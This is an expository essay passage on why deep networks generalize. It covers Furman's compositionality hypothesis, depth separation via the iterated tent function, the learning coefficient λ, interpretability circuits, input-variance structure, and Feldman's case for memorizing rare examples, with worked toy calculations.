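The essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026), by Zach Furman, proposes that natural problems are compositional, meaning they can be solved by combining small steps that each use only a few inputs. It first argues that natural problems must have some special structure. DeVore, Howard and Micchelli proved in 1989 that the number of parameters needed to approximate every function of d inputs to within an error ε grows like ε^(−d/r), where r measures how smooth the functions are. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so with r = 2 and ε = 0.1 the formula gives 10^1,536 parameters, but real image classifiers work with a few million.

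This shows that the functions that arise in practice are not arbitrary, but other kinds of structure could also explain the low number. Furman's case for composition rests partly on depth separation theorems, which describe functions that deep networks can compute with few units but shallow networks can compute only with exponentially many. He admits that most of these functions are mathematical constructions, each too specific to reveal much about realistic tasks on its own.

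One such function lets us connect composition to λ. The tent function rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1, and two hinge units can compute it. Applying it ten times in a row gives a zigzag with 1,023 bends.

| Network | Hidden units | λ | λ log n at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, just wide enough | 1,023 | about 1,023 | 9,400 nats |
| Ten hidden layers of two units | 20 | at most 30.5 | at most 281 nats |

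In the shallow network, each bend has two numbers to adjust, so each adds about 1 to λ. The deep network has only 61 parameters, so its λ is at most 30.5. Small errors in its early layers grow as they pass through the later ones, which raises the constant term in the free energy. By a rough count, this adds less than 200 nats, so the deep network keeps most of its advantage. A function with a short description can therefore have a low λ in a deep network.

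Furman's evidence about real tasks comes from the insides of trained networks. Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They found a unit that responds to dog heads and traced its inputs to units that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. Detectors for different objects share the same early edge detectors. The circuits that networks learn for modular addition are another example.

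These cases show that networks can find compositional solutions. It is less clear how common such solutions are, since, as Furman acknowledges, clean results like these are rare. He argues that other networks may be hard to interpret because current tools are applied at the wrong level, much as someone probing single transistors would struggle to understand a video game. He may be right, but this explanation makes the hypothesis difficult to refute.

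Others have reached a similar idea through theory. Skalse expects fully connected networks to favour functions that small Boolean circuits can compute. A participant in a later discussion of the theory also thought that the right measure of simplicity was circuit size, not Kolmogorov complexity. This participant recommended asking from scratch why functions with small circuits get more prior probability, since the local geometry around one parameter may be a poor guide in heavily overparameterized networks. Furman is more hopeful that singular learning theory can help make the idea precise.

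### Inputs that vary mostly in a few directions

Natural inputs also have a distinctive structure, regardless of their labels. Yang, Mao and Chaudhari (2022), in *Does the Data Induce Capacity Control in Deep Learning?*, measured how much the inputs of typical data sets vary in each direction. From largest to smallest, the variances dropped steeply at first and then spread over an exponentially large range. The curvature of the trained networks' losses had a similar pattern, so large changes to many combinations of weights hardly affected the loss. Networks trained on inputs without this pattern generalized poorly.

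The limiting value of λ doesn't capture this effect. Consider linear regression with 1,000 inputs, where the variance in the kth direction is e^(−k/10). Since every variance is positive, λ = 500. But with unit noise, weights of order one and 50,000 examples, only about the first 108 directions have enough variance to matter, so the learner behaves as if λ were about 54. It would need more than 10⁴³ examples for all 1,000 directions to matter. An estimate λ̂ at a realistic sample size would therefore be closer to 54 than to 500.

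But the variances alone can't explain the random-label experiments, because Zhang and colleagues used the same photographs with both the true and the random labels. The pattern in the inputs makes some rules easy to learn, but the labels must also depend on the inputs in a way that a network can learn from the high-variance directions.

### Rules with exceptions

The proposals so far treat natural data as if a simple rule covered all of them. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Vitaly Feldman (2019) argues that natural data also contain many rare kinds of example, and that a learner has to memorize some of these to get close to the lowest possible error. A kind of example with probability 1/n has a 63% chance of appearing at least once among n training examples. If such kinds make up a fifth of the data and each has its own arbitrary label, a learner that remembers every training example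 will know the labels for about 13% of all test cases, which a learner that doesn't memorize would have to guess.

On this view, a good learner needs to be able to store a rule while adding little to λ, and to store exceptions while adding a moderate amount. We can build a model like this for 1,000 inputs with two labels. Let the log-odds for input i be a + u_i³, where a is shared and each input has its own u_i. The true log-odds are +2 for ordinary inputs and −2 for exceptions. Setting a = 2 covers the ordinary inputs with u_i = 0, and each of these contributes 1/6 to λ. Each exception needs a nonzero u_i and contributes 1/2. The last column shows the result of replacing u_i³ with u_i.

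| Exceptions among 1,000 inputs | λ with u_i³ | λ with u_i |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 167.2 | 500 |
| 100 | 200.5 | 500 |
| 500 | 333.8 | 500 |

With cubes, λ rises by 1/3 for each exception, so it distinguishes a rule with a few exceptions from an arbitrary table. Without cubes, the model can express exactly the same log-odds, but λ is 500 in all three rows. The data in the first two rows contain a simple rule either way, but λ reflects it only when the architecture favors following the rule over departing from it.
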